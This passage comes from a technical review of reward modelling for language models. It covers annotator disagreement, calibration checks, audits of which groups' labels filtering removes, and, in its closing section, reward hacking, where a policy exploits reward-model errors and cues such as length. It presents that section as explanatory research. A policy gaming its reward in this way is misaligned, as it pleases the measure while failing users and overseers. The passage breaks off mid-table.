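| Bradley-Terry, majority label | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier version | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

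The new model detected disagreement better than the Bradley-Terry models without losing accuracy, but its AUROC of 0.615 is modest. About 11% of MultiPref pairs are diverging, meaning that annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. If the disagreement scores of diverging and other pairs are normally distributed with equal variance, flagging the fifth of pairs with the highest scores would catch about a third of the diverging ones, and only about 17% of the flagged pairs would be diverging. The AUROC estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.04, because 500 test pairs would include only about 55 diverging ones.

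The thresholds and strength ratings matter because votes alone determine only the ratio of the quality difference to the noise. Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels for each response: whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of people say a response clears the low bar and 50% the high one, the mean and standard deviation of its quality are both about 1.

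On MultiPref, adding these labels raised RewardBench accuracy from 73.2% to as much as 82.1%. But the labels came from a strong public reward model or from language models, not from people. Much of the gain could therefore come from copying a better judge, and the predicted spread may not reflect how much people disagree.

A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it can't represent the ratings of a response that half of people love and half hate. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it into a score. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of scores that can have several peaks. The paper compares these samples with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2 using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to match another. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.804, compared with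 1.030 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the diffusion model did better than the baseline on this measure but worse on two others.

The model produced several peaks for 63.2% of the responses that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 37.6% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. Several peaks are therefore weak evidence that people disagree. The human ratings are also hard to interpret because each response has only a few. Suppose opinion has a single peak, with 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of people giving the five possible ratings, from lowest to highest. If three people rate the response, there is a 40% chance that their ratings will have a gap between them and look like separate clusters.

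### Separate models for groups

If a developer knows who labelled each pair, they can train a separate reward model for each annotator or group. Each model then has more consistent labels but fewer of them. If a group labelled 5% of a 40,000-pair dataset, its model has 2,000 pairs to train on.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) object that demographic groups explain only part of the variation in preferences, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. They instead learn a small set of reward models from vote shares alone, without annotator identities. Each model has a weight, and for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the models that prefer A should match the share of people who prefer A. For example, if people split 70/30 between detailed and brief answers, the simplest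 set has one model with weight 0.7 that prefers detail and another with weight 0.3 that prefers brevity. Their method adds the models one at a time, training each on the error that remains.

The set had a lower squared error than the best possible single reward model that counts only which response scores higher. This comparison is weak because such a model treats a 70/30 pair as 100/0, whereas an ordinary reward model can predict 70% by learning the right gap between the two responses' scores. The set adds several consistent points of view, each of which can be used to train its own policy.

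Vote shares alone don't show whether the same people hold two preferences. Suppose 30% of people prefer brief answers and 30% prefer casual ones. If they are the same people, a policy that gives brief, casual answers would satisfy both preferences for 30% of users. If the two preferences are independent, it would do so for only 9%. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing which votes came from the same person.

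Having an accurate reward model for each user doesn't guarantee equally good policies. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, found that some users' reward models were harder to optimise than others, so those users got worse policies. It helped to start training these users' policies from ones already trained for other users. The experiments used simulated robots and scripted users. The same problem could arise with language models, but the paper didn't test this.

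### What policy training can do with disagreement

A policy can train on a cautious score, such as μ − λs, that lowers the reward of responses whose scores vary widely. With λ = 0.4, the middling response from the earlier example keeps its score of 3, while the one that people rated either 1 or 5 drops to 2.2.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this idea on HH-RLHF's combined helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard model did so 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that predicted probabilities for a fixed set of scores did so 32.1% of the time when they used its average, but only 13.4% when they used the bottom 1% of its distribution. Using the bottom 1% gave 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.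 They didn't train a policy on these scores. The two sets of labels also conflicted for a known reason, so a developer could instead have trained a separate reward model on each.

Gains on ordinary benchmarks are much smaller. Wang, He and colleagues used a λ of 0.4 to pick the best of several responses, which improved results by 0.06 to 0.38 points. Fang and colleagues also found that using cautious scores to select responses gave better ones, as judged by a separate reward model.

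Penalising variance in the reward works against minorities. Information about the Pell Grant matters greatly to some users and annoys others, so its score would have a wide spread and the penalty would make the chatbot even less likely to mention it. The penalty makes sense when people disagree about harm, but it is a poor default when they differ in taste or need.

Disagreement can also change what the policy does. If people read the prompt differently, it can ask what the user meant. If they want different things, Halpern and colleagues describe three options:

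- Offer several answers, or combine them into one that most people could accept.
- Let users choose the policy that suits them.
- Pick a policy at random for each request, in proportion to its weight, so that minority tastes appear about as often as people hold them.

Random selection suits stories and images better than medical advice, where a user needs the right answer every time.

Developers who use these methods may also need to change how they evaluate the result. Zhang and colleagues found that an LLM judge picked a winner on 76.0% of MultiPref pairs with strong opposing preferences, compared with 73.1% of pairs where people agreed. For ambiguous prompts, another judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification. A policy that has learned to ask for clarification could therefore score worse even if users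 prefer it.

### More labels, and noise that looks like opinion

Vote shares require several labels per pair, and the labels needed for three votes on each pair could instead cover three times as many pairs with one vote each. One way to use fewer labels is to collect repeated votes on a sample of pairs and train a distributional model to predict disagreement on the rest, but the AUROC figures show that these predictions are still unreliable.

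These methods can also treat annotators' mistakes as real differences of opinion. If half the annotators miss a wrong digit in a drug dose, a soft label of 0.5 trains the reward model to treat the two doses as equally good. A distributional model may learn that the answers are divisive, and a set of reward models may include one that prefers the wrong dose. A flip-rate model carries the opposite risk, because it can treat a real minority view as labeling error.

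The retest described earlier can help detect when a split in the labels comes from people answering inconsistently. In that case, a distributional model would learn mostly noise, and a policy designed to serve both sides of the split would be based on guesses.

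## Checking the reward model's calibration

Filters, margins, noise corrections and soft labels often change how far apart a reward model scores two responses without changing which one scores higher. A developer who checks only ranking accuracy can miss this change, which a calibration test can detect.

### The test

1. For each held-out pair, compute σ(gap), the implied probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response. It lies between 50% and 100%.
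2. Sort the pairs into bins by this probability.
3. In each bin, compare the average implied probability with the share of votes for the higher-scoring response.
4. Average the differences, ignoring their signs and weighting each bin by its share of the pairs. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |observed share − implied probability|

Here n_b is the number of pairs in a bin and N is the total.

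5. Repeat the calculation for weak and strong pairs separately.

The last step matters because errors on the two kinds of pair can cancel out. This table shows 1,000 invented pairs, half of them weak.

| Implied probability | Weak pairs | Observed share, weak | Strong pairs | Observed share, strong | Observed share, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 200 | 52% | 100 | 61% | 55% |
| 70% | 200 | 58% | 200 | 82% | 70% |
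| 90% | 100 | 66% | 200 | 96% | 86% |

Over all pairs, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 1.2 points (0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 4), which looks excellent. On the weak pairs, it is 10.8 points (0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 12 + 0.2 × 24), and the model is overconfident in every bin. On the strong pairs, it is 8.4 points, and the model is underconfident in every bin.

Developers should use separate votes to sort pairs into weak and strong and to score the model. An 80/20 pair sometimes gets a 3–2 vote by chance, so using the same five votes for both would make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident on weak pairs. With ten votes per pair, a developer can use five to sort and five to score.

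The order of the responses can also spoil the test. Many datasets list the chosen response first. If the developer always computes the probability that this response is preferred, the observed share is 100% in every bin, and the ECE measures only how far the model's probabilities fall below 100%. Step 1 avoids this by starting from the higher-scoring response. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, avoids it by including every pair in both orders with opposite labels.

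A model can have a low ECE without being useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model can reach an ECE of zero by always predicting the average. A reward model that gave every response the same score would do this, because it would predict 50% for every pair and, if each pair is counted in both orders, be right half the time. Developers should also report the log loss or the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. Both penalise a model that can't tell strong pairs from weak ones.

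Chance also inflates the ECE. With 1,000 single-label pairs spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of about 3 points.

### Unfiltered pairs with several votes

One label per pair is enough to estimate the overall ECE, because each bin averages over many pairs. Checking individual pairs requires more than one label for each. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) proposes comparing the prediction for each item with the distribution of human judgments on that item. For a preference pair, this is the distance between σ(gap) and the vote share.

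With few votes, that distance overstates the model's error. Halpern and colleagues prove that the squared error measured against n votes includes, on average, an excess of p(1 − p)/n that no model can remove, where p is the true share. For a 60/40 pair with five votes, this is 0.048, or a typical miss of about 22 percentage points. With at least two votes per pair, a developer can estimate the excess as s(1 − s)/(n − 1), where s is the observed share, and subtract it.

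The test pairs must also be unfiltered. Suppose there are 1,000 test pairs with one label each, half from a population that splits 60/40 and half from one that splits 90/10. A signed filter that cuts at zero removes the roughly 250 labels that go against the majority.

| Model | ECE on all pairs | ECE on filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts 60% and 90%, correctly | 0 points | 22 points |
| Predicts 99% for every pair | 24 points | 1 point |

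The filtered test ranks the two models in the wrong order, and so does a test that replaces the votes with majority labels. An absolute filter removes the near-ties, so it hides any errors the model makes on them.

Some public datasets, including HelpSteer3, are already filtered. The original release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, though Zhang and colleagues later released all the annotations. Halpern and colleagues used a set of Reddit summary comparisons that is better suited to this test because it has 3,217 pairs with an average of 7.6 annotators each.

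### What each treatment should do

The next table shows the preference probability a model would learn under each treatment, given many similar pairs with one accurate label each. The filter results assume that an accurate model scored the pairs, giving score gaps of 0.41 for 60/40 pairs and 2.20 for 90/10 pairs.

| Treatment | 60/40 pairs | 90/10 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss or soft labels | 60% | 90% |
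| Absolute filter, cut at 1 | Extrapolated | 90% |
| Signed filter, cut at −1 | 60% | Towards 100% |
| Signed filter, cut at 0 | Towards 100% | Towards 100% |
| Margin of 1 | 68% | 96% |
| Label smoothing, flip rate 0.1 | 58% | 82% |
| Debiased loss, flip rate 0.1 | 63% | Towards 100% |

With an absolute filter, the reward model should stay calibrated on the pairs that remain. Its predictions for near-ties depend on what it learned from clearer pairs, and they could be either overconfident or underconfident.

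A mild signed filter damages the strong pairs first. The minority labels on 90/10 pairs have gaps of −2.20, so the filter removes them before those on 60/40 pairs, which have gaps of −0.41.

Soft labels and smoothing may both give better-calibrated models than the standard loss, because they make the model less likely to memorise a single vote.

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on whether to train on majority labels or individual votes. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave its favoured response an average probability of 66%. Training on every annotator's label reduced this to 58%, closer to the 50% expected if people who see a tie would choose at random. But on pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the average fell from 79% to 67%. The model trained on every label may therefore be underconfident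 on clear pairs, although four matching votes don't prove that everyone would agree. A public 27-billion-parameter Skywork model was more confident on both groups, at 76% for ties and 84% for clear preferences.

### Filtering and "calibrated accuracy"

Lin and colleagues report that their absolute filter raised the reward model's "calibrated accuracy". This is the average probability, σ(chosen score − rejected score), that the model gives to the labelled choice on 1,000 unfiltered HH-RLHF test pairs. It rose as they filtered more of the training data and fell as they removed data at random, while actual accuracy stayed about the same in both cases. They conclude that pairs with small gaps harm the reward model.

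The filtered models gave more probability to the labelled choices, but a model can do this by becoming more confident, without being better calibrated. Suppose a model picks the labelled response 70% of the time and always has the same confidence, c, in its pick. Its calibrated accuracy is 0.7c + 0.3(1 − c), which keeps rising until c reaches 100%.

| Confidence | Accuracy | Calibrated accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
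|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 54% | 10 points | 0.63 |
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 0 points | 0.61 |
| 90% | 70% | 66% | 20 points | 0.76 |
| 99% | 70% | 70% | 29 points | 1.39 |

A rise from 54% to 58% would improve calibration, but a rise from 58% to 66% would seriously worsen it. Either is possible because reward models can start out underconfident, as one of Bai and colleagues' models did.

Lin and colleagues could settle this with the models and test pairs they already have. They could first compare each model's average confidence in the response it scores higher with its accuracy. If the confidence is higher, the model is overconfident on average. The ECE and log loss on the same pairs would then show whether filtering helped overall. They could also rescale each model's score gaps to fit a separate set of unfiltered labels before computing the log loss. If the model trained on filtered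 data still did better, it would have learned more than to produce larger gaps.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements of calibration vary widely, partly because they test different things. In *RewardUQ*, models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback had an ECE below 10 points on RewardBench. The smaller models gave most pairs a probability near 50% but were slightly overconfident when they gave a higher probability.

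*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an ECE of 26.7 points for a baseline model on the same benchmark, and 10.6 and 5.2 points for two versions of its own model. Those two versions were also more accurate, at 81.0% and 90.9% compared with 69.6% for the baseline. These figures come from sorting responses into bad, normal and good, so they don't directly measure the calibration of probabilities for pairs. *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of only 2.8 points on part of RM-Bench, but that figure comes from fitting a correction on half of the data and testing on the other half.

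*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and using questions with one correct response out of four. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the calibration and accuracy rankings didn't match exactly. The link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that a model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in the last two categories because a small error can make a whole answer wrong.

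These benchmarks mark one answer as correct and don't record vote shares. A model that correctly predicts that people split 60/40 on a pair would look underconfident if the benchmark always counted the majority's choice as correct. Low ECE on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model handles contested pairs well.

### When the size of the gap matters

Calibration makes no difference if a developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several responses, because that choice depends only on the order of the scores. The optimal policy under the KL penalty also depends on the size of each gap between scores relative to β, although Halpern and colleagues argue that trained policies depend largely on the order.

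Doubling β exactly cancels an error that doubles every reward gap, but no single value of β can correct an error that scales gaps by different factors. For example, the signed filter that cuts at −1 might raise the gap on 90/10 pairs from 2.2 to 4.6 while leaving it at 0.41 on 60/40 pairs.

The size of the gap matters in three other situations:

- **Averaging scores across prompts.** Suppose policy X beats policy Y by 0.4 on nine prompts and loses by 4 on a tenth. Y has the higher average. If the correct gap on the tenth prompt is 2, X does. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between a response's score and its rank differed from prompt to prompt.
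- **Adding rewards together.** Suppose a helpfulness model should prefer A by 0.41 and a safety model prefers B by 0.60. B should win. If a margin of 1 inflates the first gap to 0.73, A wins.
- **Using a threshold.** A developer might send a pair to a human when neither response has a 75% chance of being preferred. An overconfident model would send too few. A threshold on a single response's score is even less reliable, because training determines only the gaps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step before using reward scores for routing or safety checks.

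How much these errors affect trained language models remains an open question. Thies and colleagues leave it to future work, and *RewardUQ* deliberately evaluates reward models without training policies on them.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair divides every reward gap by one number, the temperature T:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r_A − r_B) / T)

The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out pairs. A T above 1 means the model was overconfident. If pairs that split 90/10 have a reward gap of 4.4, dividing by a T of 2 gives the correct gap of 2.2. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) favours this method because a single parameter is hard to overfit and leaves the order of the predictions unchanged.

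Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, tested temperature scaling on an LLM judge based on Google's Gemma 2. It reduced the ECE from 12.9 to 8.3 points, while agreement with the majority stayed at 80.7%. Training the judge with a reward based on the Brier score gave a similar ECE of 8.8 points but raised agreement to 87.1%. Temperature scaling thus matched the trained judge's calibration without improving the choices themselves. (The votes came from Google's Gemini model playing different personas, so the test doesn't show how well either method predicts human disagreement.)

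Temperature scaling can undo much of the effect of a constant margin. With a margin of 1, the 60/40 and 90/10 pairs have gaps of 0.73 and 3.10. Dividing both gaps by a temperature T of 1.5 gives probabilities of 62% and 89%, close to the correct 60% and 90%. Temperature scaling can't correct for the signed filter that cuts at −1. A T of about 2.1 would bring the inflated gap of 4.6 down to 2.2, but it would also reduce the prediction for 60/40 pairs to 55%.

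More flexible corrections have a similar limit, because they give the same probability to any two pairs with the same gap. Platt scaling, which *WildReward* uses, replaces the gap with a · gap + b before applying the sigmoid. For preference pairs, b should be zero, because the probabilities for A and B must still add up to 100% when the responses swap places. Histogram binning, which *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) applies to public preference models, replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin. In the first table of this section, the model gives 70% both to weak pairs that split 58/42 and to strong pairs that split 82/18, so correcting them requires information beyond the gap.

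The pairs used to fit the correction also need to be unfiltered. If a signed filter has removed every label that contradicts the model, the log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the correction makes the model almost certain about every pair.

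## Checking whose views were removed

A reward model can pass a calibration test on pooled data and still serve one group of people badly. Filtering adds to this risk because the models that score the pairs are usually trained on everyone's labels together, and a reward model trained this way tends to learn the majority group's preferences (*PAFO*, 2026). A signed filter based on such a model will remove a minority's labels wherever the minority disagrees with the majority. Developers can check for this by comparing the labels they kept with the labels they dropped.

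### The audit

1. Start from the labels as first collected, and record each annotator's group, the topic and the language. Earlier quality checks also remove people. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, excluded about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too fast or giving uniform answers.
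2. Compute the retention rate (labels kept divided by labels collected) for each group, topic and language, and then for each combination of group and topic. For a weighting method, use the total weight instead of the number of labels kept.
3. On pairs with several votes, find the share of dropped labels that went against the majority, and compare it with the share among all labels. If 15% of all labels dissent but 60% of the dropped ones do, the filter is mainly removing dissent.
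4. Train one reward model on all the data, one on the filtered data and one on a random sample of the same size. Compare their accuracy and log loss on each group's unfiltered held-out labels.
5. Compare what the kept and dropped labels favour, such as longer answers or refusals. People who share a view may have no recorded trait in common.

Topics matter because a scoring model's errors can depend on whom a question is about. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested a public reward model on questions designed to reveal stereotypes. On the nationality questions, its accuracy ranged from 33% for those about Asian people to 55% for those about Italians.

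Few public datasets contain enough information for the whole audit. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) point out that PRISM is unusual in pairing preferences with detailed demographics. If a dataset has only annotator IDs, a developer can still compute each annotator's retention rate and read the labels of those with the lowest rates.

### An example with 1,000 pairs

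Suppose 1,000 pairs have one label each, 200 from a religious minority and the rest from the majority. The two groups have the same preferences except on the 100 pairs about how to reply to someone who is grieving, where the majority prefers a secular reply and the minority a religious one. Annotators write their own prompts, and minority annotators mention their faith when they ask about grief, so a reward model can learn to treat those prompts differently. One label in ten is a slip, where the annotator picked the response they liked less.

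The developer drops every label that contradicts an outside reward model whose scores always match the majority's preference, then retrains on the remaining labels and tests on 1,000 new, unfiltered pairs with the same mix. The label counts in the table follow from these assumptions, but the accuracy figures are invented.

| Labels | Collected | Dropped | Retention rate | Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after filtering |
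|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, other topics | 720 | 72 | 90% | 75% | 80% |
| Minority, other topics | 180 | 18 | 90% | 75% | 80% |
| Majority, grief | 80 | 8 | 90% | 75% | 80% |
| Minority, grief | 20 | 18 | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 116 | 88.4% | 74.9% | 78.6% |

Overall accuracy rises by 3.7 points even though the minority's accuracy on grief falls from 70% to 10%. A breakdown by group alone would barely show this drop, because the minority's accuracy across all topics falls only from 74.5% to 73%. The drop on grief means 12 fewer correct answers in 1,000, so any filter that gains more than 12 elsewhere will raise overall accuracy.

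The two minority labels on grief that survive filtering are both labeling mistakes, because minority annotators agree with the outside model on grief only by mistake. The retrained model therefore learns to prefer the secular reply for everyone. A test set filtered in the same way would hide the problem, because its only minority labels on grief would also be mistakes and the model would match them all.

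If the prompts gave no clue to the annotator's group, accuracy would not reveal the effect of filtering. The 100 grief labels favour the secular reply by 74 to 26, so a model trained on all of them would already pick it every time, and its accuracy on the minority's labels would be 10% before and after filtering. But the probability the model gives to the religious reply would fall from 26% towards zero, which would show up in log loss.

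An absolute filter can remove a topic while treating the groups equally. If the scoring model has learned the 74/26 split, the grief pairs have a gap of 1.05 and the others a gap of 2.20. A cutoff of 1.5 would drop every grief pair and no others. Each group would lose 10% of its labels, so the loss would show up only in the retention rate by topic.

Twenty pairs are too few to measure accuracy in a real audit. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 10 percentage points with 20 pairs and 3 with 200, so the developer may need to collect extra test labels from small groups. Checking many combinations of group and topic also produces false alarms. With 10 groups and 20 topics, about 10 of the 200 combinations would look significant at the 5% level by chance.

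### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues tested what happens when a filter removes people instead of pairs. They went back to the harm ratings in PluriHarms and measured each annotator's inconsistency in three steps:

1. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. The researchers kept a theme label only if all three models agreed on it.
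2. For each theme in which an annotator had rated at least five prompts, they computed the variance of that person's ratings.
3. They divided this by the variance expected in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings within a theme were no more alike than ratings picked at random.

The more consistent half of annotators rated harm 13.19 points higher on average than the rest, on a 100-point scale. Inconsistency correlated negatively with average harm rating (−0.65). Filtering out the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

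An appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and used a rating of 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half of annotators flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% may combine these 28 flips, which would fit a set of about 150 prompts. If so, removing the inconsistent half flipped about 11% of verdicts. The simulation didn't test random halves, which would have shown how many verdicts flip by chance.

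Annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of their inconsistency. In a statistical model of 97 annotators, the theme accounted for about half of the variance these traits left unexplained, and stable differences between annotators accounted for only about a tenth. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers can't use these traits to screen out inconsistent annotators.

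The experiment shows that a consistency filter can change the verdicts a dataset records. The inconsistent annotators were not a demographic minority, so the experiment doesn't show that such a filter removes a minority's views. The annotators rated single prompts, and the researchers didn't train a reward model on the ratings, so the experiment also doesn't show whether filtering would improve one.

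The inconsistent annotators tended to see less harm than the others. An audit by demographic group might find nearly equal retention rates and miss that the filter had removed many of the most permissive raters, so it should also compare what the kept and dropped labels favour.

Some of these annotators may have rated carefully. Suppose one person rates every prompt about self-harm above 90, while another gives 10 to a question about helping a friend and 95 to a request for methods. The second person's ratings vary more within the theme, so the measure can class them as inconsistent even if they follow a clear rule. Asking people to rate the same prompts twice would avoid this problem.

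### What HelpSteer2 left out

The original release of *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) excluded samples with high disagreement. If the first three helpfulness ratings of a response differed by more than two points, two more people rated it. As in HelpSteer3, the researchers then kept the three closest ratings and dropped the sample if those were still too far apart. This step removed about 10% of the samples. The vendor also removed annotators who often disagreed with others. In total, the project excluded about half of all annotations.

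Keeping only the three closest ratings can make raters appear to agree about a response when they don't. If five people give 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1, the average is 3.4. The rule keeps 5, 5 and 4, which average 4.7, and the response stays in the dataset with no record of the other two ratings.

The rule also gives majorities disproportionate influence. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of annotators, members of each group rate alike, and the two groups differ by more than two points on some responses. The minority's ratings of such a response would be kept only if it supplied at least three of the five annotators. That would happen 5.8% of the time, well below the minority's 20% share of annotators. Minority annotators would also disagree with others more often, which would put them at greater risk of removal.

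Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines during the project, which would have resolved some misunderstandings, so not all of the lost disagreement was opinion. They also acknowledged that ratings can differ because of individual preferences, and chose the two-point limit as a compromise. Agreement on helpfulness rose from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.79, partly because they discarded conflicting ratings. A Llama 3 70B reward model scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, compared with 73.9% after training on HH-RLHF.

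A model trained on this release has few examples from which to learn where people strongly disagree. The validation set comes from the same filtered data, so testing on it can't reveal this gap. Zhang and colleagues note that two large public reward models, one from Skywork and one from NVIDIA, were trained on versions of HelpSteer2. This may help explain the Skywork model's high confidence on ties, described earlier, although its other training data may also have contributed.

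Some exclusions happened before anyone rated a response. The researchers removed every non-English prompt because all the annotators were based in the United States and worked in English. A retention rate computed from the collected labels would not reflect this exclusion, because the removed prompts were never labeled.

### Results by group

The closest evidence comes from *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, which trains separate reward models on PRISM labels from seven countries. It reports how often two public reward models agreed with each country's test labels before any training on that country's labels. A signed filter that cuts at zero keeps only the pairs where the model agrees with the label, so these agreement rates are also the filter's retention rates.

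| Country | OpenAssistant model | Tülu 3 model |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 64% | 63% |
| Israel | 63% | 63% |
| Canada | 60% | 69% |
| Australia | 60% | 66% |
| New Zealand | 57% | 62% |
| Chile | 55% | 64% |
| Mexico | 52% | 52% |

With the OpenAssistant model, the filter would drop 48% of the Mexican labels but only 36% of the South African ones. Mexico has the highest removal rate with both models, whereas Chile's rate depends heavily on which model does the scoring. These differences are uncertain because each country's test set contains only 15% of its participants, and the researchers included countries with as few as 21. A test set could contain only three or four people.

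The researchers also tried giving less weight to labels that the outside model contradicted. For example, if that model scores the rejected response 1.4 higher than the chosen one, the pair's weight falls from 1 to 0.25. With the OpenAssistant model, this raised accuracy on all South African test pairs from 61.8% to 64.8%, but lowered it from 25.7% to 17.8% on the pairs where the South African label contradicted the outside model. The 1,000-pair example shows the same trade-off between overall accuracy and accuracy on dissenting labels.

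Weighting did less well in the other countries. Accuracy on contradicted pairs fell in all seven, from 27.4% to 18.2% on average. Overall accuracy rose only in South Africa and, very slightly, Australia, and the average fell from 62.1% to 61.1%.

These results don't show that the weighting removed South African views. Some contradicted labels are mistakes, and the researchers warn against treating contradicted labels as authentic cultural values. A label counts as contradicted when the outside model ranks the pair the other way, and each country's model started from that outside model. Lower weights on those pairs therefore left the country's model closer to its starting point.

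Training only on contradicted pairs also did badly. Average accuracy on such pairs rose to 63.0%, but overall accuracy fell to 46.9%. A milder version dropped the pairs on which the outside model agreed most strongly with the label, and gave less weight to contradicted ones. Its overall accuracy was 63.7%, compared with 60.3% for a random sample of the same size. With the larger Tülu 3 model, however, this kind of filtering did slightly worse than training on all the pairs.

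Ali and colleagues tested policies trained with DPO. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on responses to prompts about gender, and trained seven models on the toxicity ratings. An LLM judge scored the models' toxicity from 0 to 1. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when training used every rating, 0.229 with the average rating, 0.158 with the majority vote, 0.146 with only the first rating, and 0.039 with only the responses on which all raters agreed.

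Raters disagreed about 85% of the time, so the last training set was probably small, which may explain much of its poor result. Averages and first ratings both leave one label per response, so size doesn't explain why averages did better. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. But the comparison of ways to handle disagreement pooled all the raters, so it doesn't show whose ratings a majority vote suppressed.

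Sana and colleagues selected 145 PRISM participants to match US adults on seven traits, and trained policies with DPO on only those people's preferences. They also trained on everyone's preferences, weighting each person by their chance of selection. They judged the policies against 75 principles drawn up by a representative US panel. Policies trained on the selected group consistently ranked first, and weighting consistently beat training on everyone equally. Restoring a group's share of the labels can therefore change a policy, but this experiment didn't filter weak pairs.

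None of these studies removes weak pairs from a pooled dataset and then tests the shared reward model on each group. PRISM's demographic data would make that test possible. Community Alignment would also work, because its repeated annotations would let a developer compare each country's vote shares before and after filtering.

### Separating views from slips

Restoring every dropped label would also restore careless mistakes. In the 1,000-pair example, 98 of the 116 dropped labels were slips and only 18 recorded the annotator's preference.

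The retest described earlier can help separate considered choices from slips. If slips are independent, annotators will repeat a considered choice 90% of the time and a slip 10% of the time. Retesting all 116 dropped labels and restoring those that annotators repeat would bring back about 16 considered choices and 10 slips. Doing this for only the 26 dropped labels about grief, the topic the audit flagged, would bring back the same 16 considered choices and about one slip.

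Someone qualified should still check any factual claims before the developer restores a label. The labels can also miss some views entirely. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that people can't choose a viewpoint that no response expresses. If every reply about grief in the dataset were secular, minority annotators could only pick the reply they disliked least, and their labels might look just like everyone else's. To detect the missing view, the developer would have to add religious replies and collect new comparisons.

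## Checking for reward hacking after policy training

A reward model can be well calibrated on held-out pairs and still fail once a policy trains on it, because the policy starts to write responses unlike any in the test set. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this usually happens. Early in training, responses with higher scores are better. With further optimisation, the policy writes more responses of kinds that were rare in the reward model's training data, and superficial features can dominate the scores of these responses.

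Both keeping and removing weak pairs can contribute to reward hacking. If the developer keeps them, the reward model may memorise their noise, which leaves errors for the policy to exploit. If the developer removes them, the remaining pairs may be so easy that the reward model learns surface cues such as length and never learns finer distinctions.

### What each explanation predicts

A reward model that has memorised many arbitrary labels overrates some responses and underrates others, and a policy trained on its scores moves towards the overrated ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the cost in the simplest case, where the score is the true reward plus an independent error and both are normally distributed:

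expected gain in true reward = gain in score × V_true / (V_true + V_error)

V_true and V_error are the variances of the true reward and the error. If the error's variance is a quarter of the true reward's, 80% of any gain in score is real, and if the variances are equal, half is. The true reward still rises with the score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall in their experiments, so errors of this simple kind can't fully explain reward hacking.

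Training a policy against a reward model that relies on a surface cue can lower the true reward. For example, people may prefer a 200-word answer to a 100-word one without wanting 2,000 words, but a reward model that has learned only that longer is better will keep rewarding length.

Filtering out weak pairs can strengthen a cue such as length. Suppose the preference gap between two responses is the sum of a content difference and a length difference, which are independent and normally distributed, and the content difference has twice the standard deviation. The longer response then wins 65% of all pairs, 73% of the strongest half and 84% of the strongest tenth. Filtering therefore leaves a smaller share of pairs that the shorter response wins, which are the pairs that show length isn't decisive.

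| Check | If memorised noise is the main cause | If surface cues are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
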